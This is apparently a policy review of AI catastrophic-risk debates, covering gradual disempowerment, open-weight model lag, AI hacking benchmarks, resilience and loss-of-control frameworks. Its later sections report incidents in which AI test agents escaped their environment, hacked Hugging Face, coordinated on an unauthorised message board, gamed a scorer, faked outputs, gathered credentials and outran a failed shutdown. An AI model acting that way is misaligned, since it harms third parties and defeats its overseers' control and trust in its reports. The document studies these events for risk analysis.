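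The economic part of the argument requires much stronger AI. As long as modest systems do only some tasks and people are needed for the rest, employers have to pay people and governments can tax their wages. That would change only when AI can replace people in nearly every job, which would take a system close to AGI. So a country that deployed only modest systems would risk becoming more bureaucratic and harder to hold to account, but it would not make its citizens economically unnecessary. But if cheap systems trail the frontier by only half a year, few countries will use only modest ones for long.

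Relying on AI is also different from permanently losing power to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic means of regaining it. A country whose hospitals can't run without AI is dependent, but it meets neither condition if its parliament can still change the supplier, the rules or the goals. Even a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author is not convinced that the loss of human skills through disuse would lead to total disempowerment.

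### Whether owners and voters would correct course

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson objects that humans as a group would still control the economy even if AI did all the work, though inequality would be extreme. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If they did earn wages, competition between easily copied systems might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

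Davidson makes a similar argument about culture and the state. AI may produce most culture, but people with money will still choose what to consume, and those who choose badly will visibly suffer for it and lose status. The leaders of governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and only a few dozen leaders would have to agree on a response. He guesses that all humans losing power even though AI does what it is told is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. A reader in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly asked why, if people were starving while the economy built golden statues of AI gods, voters wouldn't elect a politician who promised to stop it.

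Defenders of the theory reply that owning something does not guarantee control over it. Property rights depend on the courts and police of a state that AI would also be changing. David Duvenaud, another co-author, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that humans who own a vast machine economy but neither produce nor decide anything could end up like kings who became figureheads. He conceded that AI might keep respecting their property, since keeping humans alive would be very cheap. The comparison with kings also partly favours the critics, because English kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and drove out James II after both tried to use their power. Owners who saw that they were losing their wealth would probably resist too.

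*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that the protections will be political, because humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. This is a weak answer to Kulveit and colleagues, who accept that elections may continue but doubt that governments will still need to care about the results. A stronger argument would need to show that voters would act early, while the state still depended on them.

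Good advice might not be enough to make people act. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of its authors said that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might be unable to solve important collective action problems. Every country might prefer that all of them slow down, while each still gains by carrying on. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that AI won't make unwise people wiser by satisfying their preferences. If someone doesn't want to question a cherished belief, an obedient assistant won't challenge it, even if the belief ruins them.

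The critics' best point is that an AI takeover or a coup might be over before anyone could respond, whereas gradual problems give people time to study them and use AI to help fix them. Davidson therefore thinks most work on gradual problems can wait, which assumes that a remedy will turn up. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who supports the theory, writes that he knows of no good solution and that all the known options seem horrible.

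Davidson also tried to make the strongest case he could for the theory, and found it more persuasive than he had expected. He imagined about 20 frontier companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of other firms adapting their models. In his scenario, people who hand more decisions to AI get ahead of their neighbours, even though humanity as a whole loses control. They adopt beliefs that justify this and come to prefer AI that plays down the long-term danger. More careful people keep some control, but their share of it shrinks.

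This version of the argument depends on AI being widespread. Davidson's argument that a few dozen leaders could coordinate works best when a few companies and governments control AI, and it fails if thousands of firms compete to give their customers an advantage over each other. Pervasive deployment therefore weakens the strongest reply to gradual disempowerment, though concentration makes it easier for someone to seize power deliberately.

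Overall, the critics make the stronger case that some humans would keep power, but they don't show that most people would. Davidson finds the mechanism much more convincing if it gradually disempowers everyone except the people who own capital and control AI, and he regards that as a real risk.

### Narrow software with catastrophic uses

Narrow systems could also contribute to a sudden catastrophe. Chin contrasts researchers who want to give superintelligence high priority with John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, who wants to spend the money elsewhere. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), Sotos points out that an intelligence can't hurt anyone without something to act through, such as weapons, laboratories or a police force. Stalin was not superintelligent, but the Soviet security apparatus enabled him to kill a million people in 1937 and 1938, which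 he could not have done in Switzerland.

Sotos uses "savant" to mean software that greatly outperforms humans in only one or a few fields, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. A malicious person with the right savant already has general intelligence, so the software only needs superhuman skill in the relevant field. A superintelligence would by definition have to excel at biology as well as other fields, so Sotos expects the biological savant to come first.

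Specialised biological design tools fit this description. They help researchers find medicines faster by narrowing a huge number of possible molecules or proteins to a few worth testing. But software that predicts harmful side effects also contains information about how to cause harm. Kasirzadeh mentions a 2022 study in which the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals investigated whether drug-discovery methods could produce toxic compounds. Defenders can use the same tools, but their job is harder because a treatment, unlike a weapon, has to be safe.

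Sotos also tries to calculate how much a superintelligence would add to the danger from humans. Suppose N people are each able to end civilisation, and each has the same independent probability P of doing so in any year. The number of years that civilisation has an even chance of surviving is then:

ln(0.5) ÷ (N × ln(1 − P))

With 3,000 such people, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year, the answer is 231 years. If a superintelligence is one more actor with the same odds, it shortens that period by 28 days. With 30,000 people, the reduction is less than seven hours. Sotos concludes that the first superintelligence might matter no more than one extra molecular biologist.

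That conclusion depends on the superintelligence being only as likely as a human to end civilisation. Sotos also considers one with a 5% chance of doing so each year, which he equates to 50,000 of his biologists. With that value, his formula gives much less reassuring results.

| People able to end civilisation | Median survival | Median survival with the 5% superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
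| 3,000 | 231 years | 13 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 8.5 years |
| 180,000 | 3.8 years | 3 years |

Superintelligence is unimportant only in the bottom row, where humans would soon destroy civilisation without it. Sotos gets the figure of 180,000 by counting everyone who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each of them had posed a one-in-a-million annual risk to civilisation since then, it would have had only about a one-in-seven chance of reaching the end of 2026. Its survival suggests that far fewer people have the ability to destroy it, or that those who do are much less dangerous than he assumed. He admits that these numbers are speculative.

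His argument shows that narrow software can be catastrophic, but it has little bearing on pervasive deployment. The danger comes from one kind of tool reaching many people with biological training, and a country could restrict that tool and still put AI in every clinic and factory. Sotos also wrote before ChatGPT. General models can now supply some of the expertise that once required a specialised program, so his savants are no longer clearly separate from the frontier. His practical advice to secure laboratories, weapons and infrastructure holds up better. These measures would help against a malicious human and might also hinder a superintelligence, which would still need time to obtain physical materials.

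### Social disruption in China

China may be an early test of whether deploying AI quickly damages a society. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Scott Singer describes two ways the plan, AI Plus, could go wrong. It could fail for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of venture capital or wasteful competition between local governments. It could also succeed so quickly that it disrupts society faster than the state can manage.

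He is most concerned about graduates. Students who do well in the gaokao, China's university entrance exam, and then take a prestigious science or engineering degree expect a good job. But a student who enters university at 18 may find at 22 that AI has transformed the field. The gaokao matters politically because Chinese families see it as a fairly equal route to success, whatever their background. AI has already put pressure on the exam. In 2025, Chinese technology companies had to turn off some AI functions nationwide during the four-day exam to prevent cheating.

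Singer's evidence for job losses from AI is that Chinese officials are preparing for them. He gives no figures. AI Plus calls for employment risk assessments, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, is rumoured to be commissioning a large study of AI and the labour market. Experts working with TC260, a technical standards body, have listed falling demand for labour and emotional dependence on AI companions among the risks. This shows that the government takes the danger seriously, but not that mass unemployment has begun. Singer also accepts that AI could create new kinds of white-collar work, and notes that China is already planning to change which degrees its universities offer.

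Unrest among graduates would still fall far short of a catastrophe. Chin describes the link as a second-order effect, in which automation causes mass unemployment and the reaction to it causes political instability and perhaps social breakdown. Any of these steps might not happen. The government could, for instance, slow deployment or pay companies to keep their staff.

China's leaders don't face competitive national elections, but they still worry about unemployed graduates because they need educated workers and a cooperative public. These are the reasons Kulveit and colleagues describe. At the current level of AI, then, even an authoritarian government has to respond when deployment hurts its citizens, and gradual disempowerment would begin when it no longer had to.

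## The case that the two strategies cannot be separated

A third group of writers doubts the assumption in both earlier arguments that governments face a choice between the two strategies. The large countries develop frontier systems and spread AI through their economies at the same time. A country that wanted only modest systems would soon have powerful ones anyway, because downloadable models catch up with the best ones within months. On this view, the harm AI does will depend less on which strategy a country picks than on how well its hospitals, power companies and ministries prepare.

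### Whether Beijing wants AGI as well

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) makes the fullest case that China pursues both strategies. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published it a month after AI Plus. Johnson describes frontier research and adoption as "two inseparable pillars". Adoption brings growth and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs free China from depending on foreign models.

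He follows both through eight years of policy. A 2017 national plan included theories of general AI in its definition of the field. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two ministries backed a new institute to build "general intelligent agents" with people's core cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city promised to pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore new routes to AGI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to seize the decisive opportunity in AI, and in June the industry ministry told its officials to plan general-purpose and industry-specific models together.

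The Beijing institute is hard to explain if China cares only about applications. Other evidence that China is pursuing AGI is weaker. Johnson says AI Plus makes AGI a national goal because it relies on agents and general models, but the directive never mentions AGI. A hospital can use agents and general models without anyone trying to build AI that matches human doctors at every task. Johnson also cites regional "general AI" contests, including one that drew more than 120 companies to Inner Mongolia, but these were contests for applications. The milestones he cites are the adoption goals of AI Plus, and he gives no budget or deadline for AGI.

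Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which draws its account of the race mostly from personal conversations, describes China's plan as "fast follow". China would try to catch up in chipmaking over about ten years. Until then, it would accept models one or two years behind America's and try to win by putting them into robots, drones and factories first. The essay infers that Chinese leaders don't expect superintelligence, since otherwise that lag would alarm them. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, likewise describes China as prioritizing cheap, open-weight and exportable systems while still investing in innovation. Both accounts fit Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's argument that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

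These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A government can pay for AGI research without racing, and Johnson's documents don't show whether China's leaders would take large risks to get there first. A fast follower adds little to the danger of an untested system at the frontier, but it shortens the leader's head start, and if it publishes its models' weights, anyone can use them.

### Who uses more AI

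The American label is no more exact, since the White House wants wide adoption as well as the most powerful models. It isn't even clear that China is ahead on adoption. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares surveys by McKinsey, Microsoft, and the software company SAS with Coleman Parkes, and finds that they contradict each other.

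| Survey | What it counted | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Overall use of AI | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

McKinsey compares Greater China with North America, so its regions differ slightly from those in the other surveys. In the SAS survey, American organisations were well behind Chinese ones in using AI at all, but marginally ahead in fully implementing it. Microsoft's percentages imply about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States, although the share of people using AI is higher in the United States. The surveys also span 16 months in which use was growing fast.

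None of them measures how many decisions AI makes without a person checking, which matters most for accidents. A firm where a few people draft emails with a chatbot counts the same as a firm that lets agents run its warehouse. The number of factory robots is a closer measure of physical exposure, though many contain little AI. China had about 2,027,000 in operation in 2024, compared with 394,000 in the United States.

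*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies worldwide that already use AI. Almost a quarter were using agents at least moderately, and only one in five had a mature way of governing them.

So the first claim holds in a weak form, because each country pursues both strategies in different proportions. That makes the national labels poor guides to risk, but it doesn't prove that a government must pursue both.

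### How long the best models stay ahead

There is better evidence that frontier capability soon becomes common. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found, for each major open-weight release, the first day a publicly available closed model (one with private weights) had reached its score on a common index. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

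Earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Other measurements mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) both put the lag at about four months. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and finds that the lag differs between benchmarks with public questions and those with private ones. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives the widest range of lags, covering the whole history of open models.

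Two other measurements cover only hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the same tests on open and closed models in mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that Epoch AI compiles from hacking benchmarks.

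| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | All-round index, December 2026 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | All-round index, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can finish | 4.4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| AISI | Hacking tests, mid-2026 | 4–7 |
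| Barry | Hacking index | 6–7 |
| Interconnects | General assessment | 6–18 |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that public ones overstate the abilities of open models, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for the questions. Figures based on public releases also leave out finished models that companies have not released, as Raschka points out. An open-weight model three months behind the best product may be much further behind the best system inside a laboratory, which is the system that worries people who fear loss of control.

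A downloadable model may also be too large for a clinic's computer or a farmer's drone. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy, says this second delay is often a couple of years, measured from when a task needs a world-class computing cluster to when a laptop's gaming chip can do it. But people can rent larger models cheaply. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek got less far in the attack.

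### Hacking ability in 2026

Hacking illustrates this because an attacker can use a new model at once, while a hospital has to buy a product, train staff and satisfy regulators. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well AI can exploit known weaknesses, and placed the model about seven months ahead of the trend.

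In June Anthropic made Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, generally available with safeguards. That same month the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's best model from February on short hacking tasks, but only Anthropic's best model from the previous November on simulated networks. Both Anthropic models came before Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the April jump.

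If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind the old trend, they will reach Mythos Preview's level around May or June 2027, more than a year after Anthropic restricted it. If an open-weight model makes a similar jump, it could get there much sooner. Frontier capability may therefore become common within a few months on average, but an ability that arrives suddenly could take over a year to spread.

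Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing its weights in November. This is one of the few precautions that stay with a model after release. A developer can't monitor downloaded copies or ban their users, who can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests and can try to teach it what the developer left out. Kimi's 64-day lag measures overall capability, so it may be further behind in hacking.

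On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network without human help. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

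The two simulations differ too much to treat the year's results as one rising score. The Last Ones represents a small, weakly defended network with a planted route in, while Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Comparing OpenAI's three models is sounder because they all attempted the same network.

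Because the safeguards were switched off, the result is also weak evidence of what a member of the public can do with GPT-6.2 Astra today. It is better evidence of what people could do with an equally capable open-weight model, whose developer could not enforce safeguards.

Real attacks rose later than the test scores. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and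 the attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

This supports the third view on two points: capability that spreads does reach criminals, and organisations that had fixed their known weaknesses were much harder to hurt. But the fixes were available before AI made the weaknesses easy to exploit, and many organisations still had not applied them.

### Preparing for what will spread

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given capability. Adaptation in this sense leaves the capability and its spread unchanged and reduces harm by other means. They argue that controlling which systems developers build, and how those systems spread, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

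In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes between two policy targets. One is the frontier, which gets more expensive to reach each year, so few organisations can afford it and governments can watch them. The other is a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, which gets cheaper every year after someone first achieves it. Preventing misuse requires targeting fixed capabilities. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

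Toner instead proposes using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available. In that time, governments could help infrastructure operators rework their security, and companies could use the best models to build defensive tools before attackers have equivalent models. They could also guard against engineered diseases by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to make vaccines quickly. She also supports short delays to open releases, because they lengthen the buffer.

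Better forecasting can also lengthen the buffer, because governments and other defenders who see a capability coming can start preparing before a model demonstrates it. The extra time matters most for slow defences, such as new control software for water systems. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because progress was clearly heading in that direction.

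In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose resilience, the ability of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it, as "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks". Their 2026 essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, compares resilience with restrictions on what companies may release. If restrictions gain only a few months, they argue, a government that wants more time will have to control open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps research. Even then, one breakthrough that makes training cheap could defeat the whole system of controls.

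Their main precedent is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, teenagers could take down major websites, and the damage ran to billions of dollars. Software makers responded by paying people to report flaws, testing programs automatically and getting better at issuing updates, while governments did not ban computers. For years before language models, free, publicly available automated tools had also been finding flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders benefited because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems.

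David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, doubts that defenders will benefit as much this time. He argues, Martin reports, that they can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so automated defence will struggle to keep up. But the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Those fixes don't protect a hospital that never installs them, though, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

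Kapoor and Narayanan have a plausible explanation for the neglect of resilience. It requires legislatures, agencies, companies and local bodies to act together, and the American federal government is bad at that kind of coordination. The president alone can restrict a few AI companies. If they are right, their preferred policy is also the one governments are least able to carry out.

RAND researchers give governments a more selfish reason to try. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that the United States is preparing for a short race to AGI when the real contest will be a long one over diffusion. Jackson adds that the country that suffers the least damage may win it. To illustrate, suppose one country gains 100 units a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents, crime and disruption, while a slower rival gains 80 and loses 10. The slower country comes out ahead,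 70 to 60. A more resilient country could therefore lose the race to AGI and still do better over time than the winner.

Jackson limits the argument to futures between radical abundance and human extinction. He also sets aside how gains and losses are distributed within a country, so a government could gain on his measure while most of its citizens lost. The measure does not easily account for gradual disempowerment. Narayanan and Kapoor partly address this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they write that resilience is also important against more diffuse risks.

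Much of the preparation is the same under either strategy. Water systems need maintenance and DNA suppliers need to screen orders whether the threat comes from a laboratory in San Francisco or a model on someone's laptop. A government can therefore start preparing without deciding which strategy is riskier. The decision still matters, because defenders have less time if the frontier moves quickly and more systems to protect if AI is widely deployed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank event, Narayanan sums up his advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion". Promoting diffusion makes it harder to improve resilience, at least until the new systems are secure.

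### When there is no second attempt

Resilience usually improves through failure. Internet security got better after worms did damage, and the people who learned from those attacks were still there to write the updates. Critics object that this can't work for a harm that ends in extinction or permanent loss of control, because nobody would be able to apply the lesson. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point about an intelligence recursion.

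The objection is only partly right about engineered pandemics. Stockpiled masks and vaccine factories work the first time they are needed, and they could greatly reduce deaths in an outbreak that would otherwise kill hundreds of millions. Governments can also practice their response on natural diseases. But these preparations require foresight, and the first attack may use a route that nobody foresaw.

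The objection is much stronger when the threat is an AI system that has escaped human control. Unlike a pathogen, a sufficiently capable AI could study any defence it knew about and look for ways around it. Toner says her argument doesn't cover this risk, because people have long experience of dangerous tools but none of machines more capable than themselves. She also doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years.

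Narayanan and Kapoor answer that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Their answer depends on their view that AI will transform society over decades. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse. If AI spreads faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, defenders will have less time to respond, even to harms that allow a second attempt.

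A loss of control could also begin inside the laboratory that trains the model, before any cheaper version exists. Better-maintained hospitals and water systems would limit some of the damage, but whether control was lost would depend on someone's decision to build the system. The strategies can be separated in that respect, though only in one direction. A country can deploy other people's models a few months later without advancing the frontier, but if it does advance the frontier, it can't count on keeping what it learns to itself.

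## Whether losing control requires a frontier model

The first two views differ most over whether people could lose control of many modest AI systems or only of very capable ones. How capable a system must be to cause trouble depends partly on how inclined it is to act against instructions and how much access people give it.

### Capability, tendency and access

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes factors inside an AI system from factors in its surroundings. The internal factors are its capabilities (what it can do under ideal conditions) and its propensities (what it tends to do in ordinary use). Researchers disagree about which capabilities would let a system escape control and at what level each becomes dangerous. The playbook therefore advises governments to concentrate on the surroundings, which people can change now.

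They divide a system's surroundings into three parts. Deployment context is the system's task and setting. The armed forces might use one system to transcribe old documents and another to select targets, but only the second is in a high-stakes context. Affordances are the means a system has of affecting the world, such as internet access or an email account. Permissions are what people have authorised it to do with those means. An agent might be able to read a social media site but not have permission to post there.

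The two strategies raise different factors.

| Factor | Concentrated frontier capability | Pervasive deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Rises as fast as developers can manage | Stays modest until cheap models catch up |
| Tendency to act against instructions | Training on long, hard tasks can reward cheating | Many firms adapt models, often with little testing |
| Deployment context | AI research inside a few laboratories | Factories, hospitals, power grids and public offices |
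| Affordances | Large computing clusters and the code for new models | Machines, payments and public records |
| Permissions | A few developers decide | Thousands of organisations decide, many of them keen to save staff time |

Frontier developers give their systems dangerous access too. Stix and colleagues count AI research, like critical infrastructure and the military, as a high-stakes context because it could set off the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. A developer can therefore create a high-stakes deployment without releasing a system to the public.

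Access is usually easier to take back than capability. A hospital needs only minutes to withdraw an agent's permission to order drugs, whereas nobody can make a published model less capable. This is an advantage of modest deployment, provided the hospital still has staff who know how to order the drugs.

Stix and colleagues doubt that limits on access will last, because organisations gain money or military advantage by loosening them. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a sufficiently capable system has enough access to cause loss of control, or could obtain that access. A misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction could then trigger it. They think most paths from that point end in loss of control, but they base this on reasoning through possible futures and attach no probabilities to it. On their account, the danger requires both capability, which comes from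 frontier development, and access, much of which comes from pervasive deployment. A country that pursues both strategies, as China and the United States do, would therefore reach the state of vulnerability soonest.

Loss of control also comes in degrees. Stix and colleagues use "deviation" for a small failure that people can easily contain, such as when an AI system deleted a database after its user told it not to modify the code. A bounded loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually contain it. A strict loss of control is permanent and affects everyone, as human extinction would. Stix and colleagues reviewed 40 scenarios from the literature and found 12 concrete enough to plot by severity and persistence. Eight were bounded, four were strict, and none resembled anything that had already happened. The researchers left out gradual disempowerment as too uncertain, so their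 scale captures the fears behind the first view better than those behind the second.

### OpenAI's incidents in July and September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models had weaker safeguards than its public products and were not supposed to have internet access. They escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July and reports that it involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

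The rest did considerable damage. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own network on 19 July. Staff connected that activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July. OpenAI could have acted sooner, because in late May an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the message board, but according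 to Axios, the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test.

OpenAI then quarantined the model most responsible and paused some training. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company. Anthropic and Meta said their own models had also hacked real systems during testing. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens of other incidents, including attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

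In a much smaller incident on 20 September, an OpenAI agent that should have been offline queried a public chatbot during an information-search test. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) says monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September and paused training again.

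A few queries to a chatbot did little harm, but this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since announcing stronger controls on 18 August. OpenAI's monitoring caught the September problem quickly, but its shutdown system didn't work, whereas in July its staff had failed to recognise what its agents were doing. Kahn adds that the research firm Transluce AI found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend in September.

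### Capability without evidence of hostile intent

In the July incident, agents found previously unknown software flaws, combined them and attacked a well-resourced company for days without human direction. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month. Both were frontier models, so the case supports the first view's claim that the most capable systems are the first to become hard to contain.

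But capability was not the only cause. OpenAI later built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during this kind of hacking exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. The model was just as capable in both cases, so the difference came from how the instructions and software affected its behaviour.

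A hundredfold reduction in the rate of dangerous attempts is less reassuring when many people use a system. Suppose a model tried something dangerous in 1% of test runs and 0.01% of ordinary ones. With these invented figures, ten thousand test runs and a million ordinary runs would each produce 100 attempts, so wide deployment can cancel the benefit of good safeguards. The attempts would not all be equally harmful, since an agent that handles invoices may have little access to anything else.

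The agents' persistence also mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it seemed impossible. Instead, some looked for answers on other companies' computers, and those that spent more effort on reasoning tended to take greater risks. OpenAI also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions.

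None of this shows that the agents wanted power or meant to harm anyone. Greenblatt's organisation, Redwood Research, investigated the case with METR, another research group. They found that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's scoring worked, so that they could trick it. Many already had the right answer but wrongly believed the scorer would reject it because they had cheated. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although more than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately faked outputs, all easy to notice. Some agents refused to take part. A Hugging Face employee also noticed that the agent ran every destructive command to the company's cloud systems only as a simulation.

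Some behaviour still fits Carlsmith's argument that power helps with almost any objective. Several agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access that the group might find useful. They did this to pass a test, which is very different from planning to disempower humanity. But a lack of malice is little protection, because Hugging Face's servers were just as compromised as they would have been in a hostile attack.

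The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, mostly covering a single week, and their agreement with the company excluded questions about its safeguards. They relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that causes a model's actions. Their findings are therefore better evidence of how the agents justified their actions that week than of how the same models would behave elsewhere.

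The July incident was probably a serious deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale, because the known damage was limited and OpenAI could stop the agents by ending its own tests. But it was harder to contain than their examples of a deviation. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last.

### Many limited agents acting as one system

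The July incident also supports an argument made by people worried about mass deployment, that agents can do more together than alone. About 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated computer, used the message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, shared discoveries and pooled computing power that OpenAI had assigned to separate tests. OpenAI thinks this let them achieve far more than any one agent might have. Most were copies of one very capable model, though, so the case doesn't establish that weak agents could do the same.

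*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes that AGI could first appear as a network of agents with complementary skills, none of them generally intelligent alone. The paper calls this "patchwork AGI". In its example, agent A must produce a financial report. It asks agent B to find news and company filings, agent C to extract figures from the filings, and agent D to write code that analyses the trends. Agent A then combines the results into an analysis that none of the agents could produce alone.

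Tomašev and colleagues expect economics to favour such networks. A frontier model costs too much for most routine tasks, so firms choose cheaper agents that are good enough, and other software directs each task to the right one. Shared communication standards make it easier for agents to find and hire each other. The network will stay sparse if connecting a new agent remains slow and expensive, but it could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it if connecting one becomes almost free.

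A patchwork AGI has no obvious moment for testing, because nobody releases it the way a developer releases a single powerful model. It might form gradually as agents gain skills, or suddenly when someone introduces a better program for coordinating them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems in many subjects that none of their members can solve, and for clusters that keep exchanging large amounts of information. People might still do some of the work, such as physical tasks, while the network set the goals.

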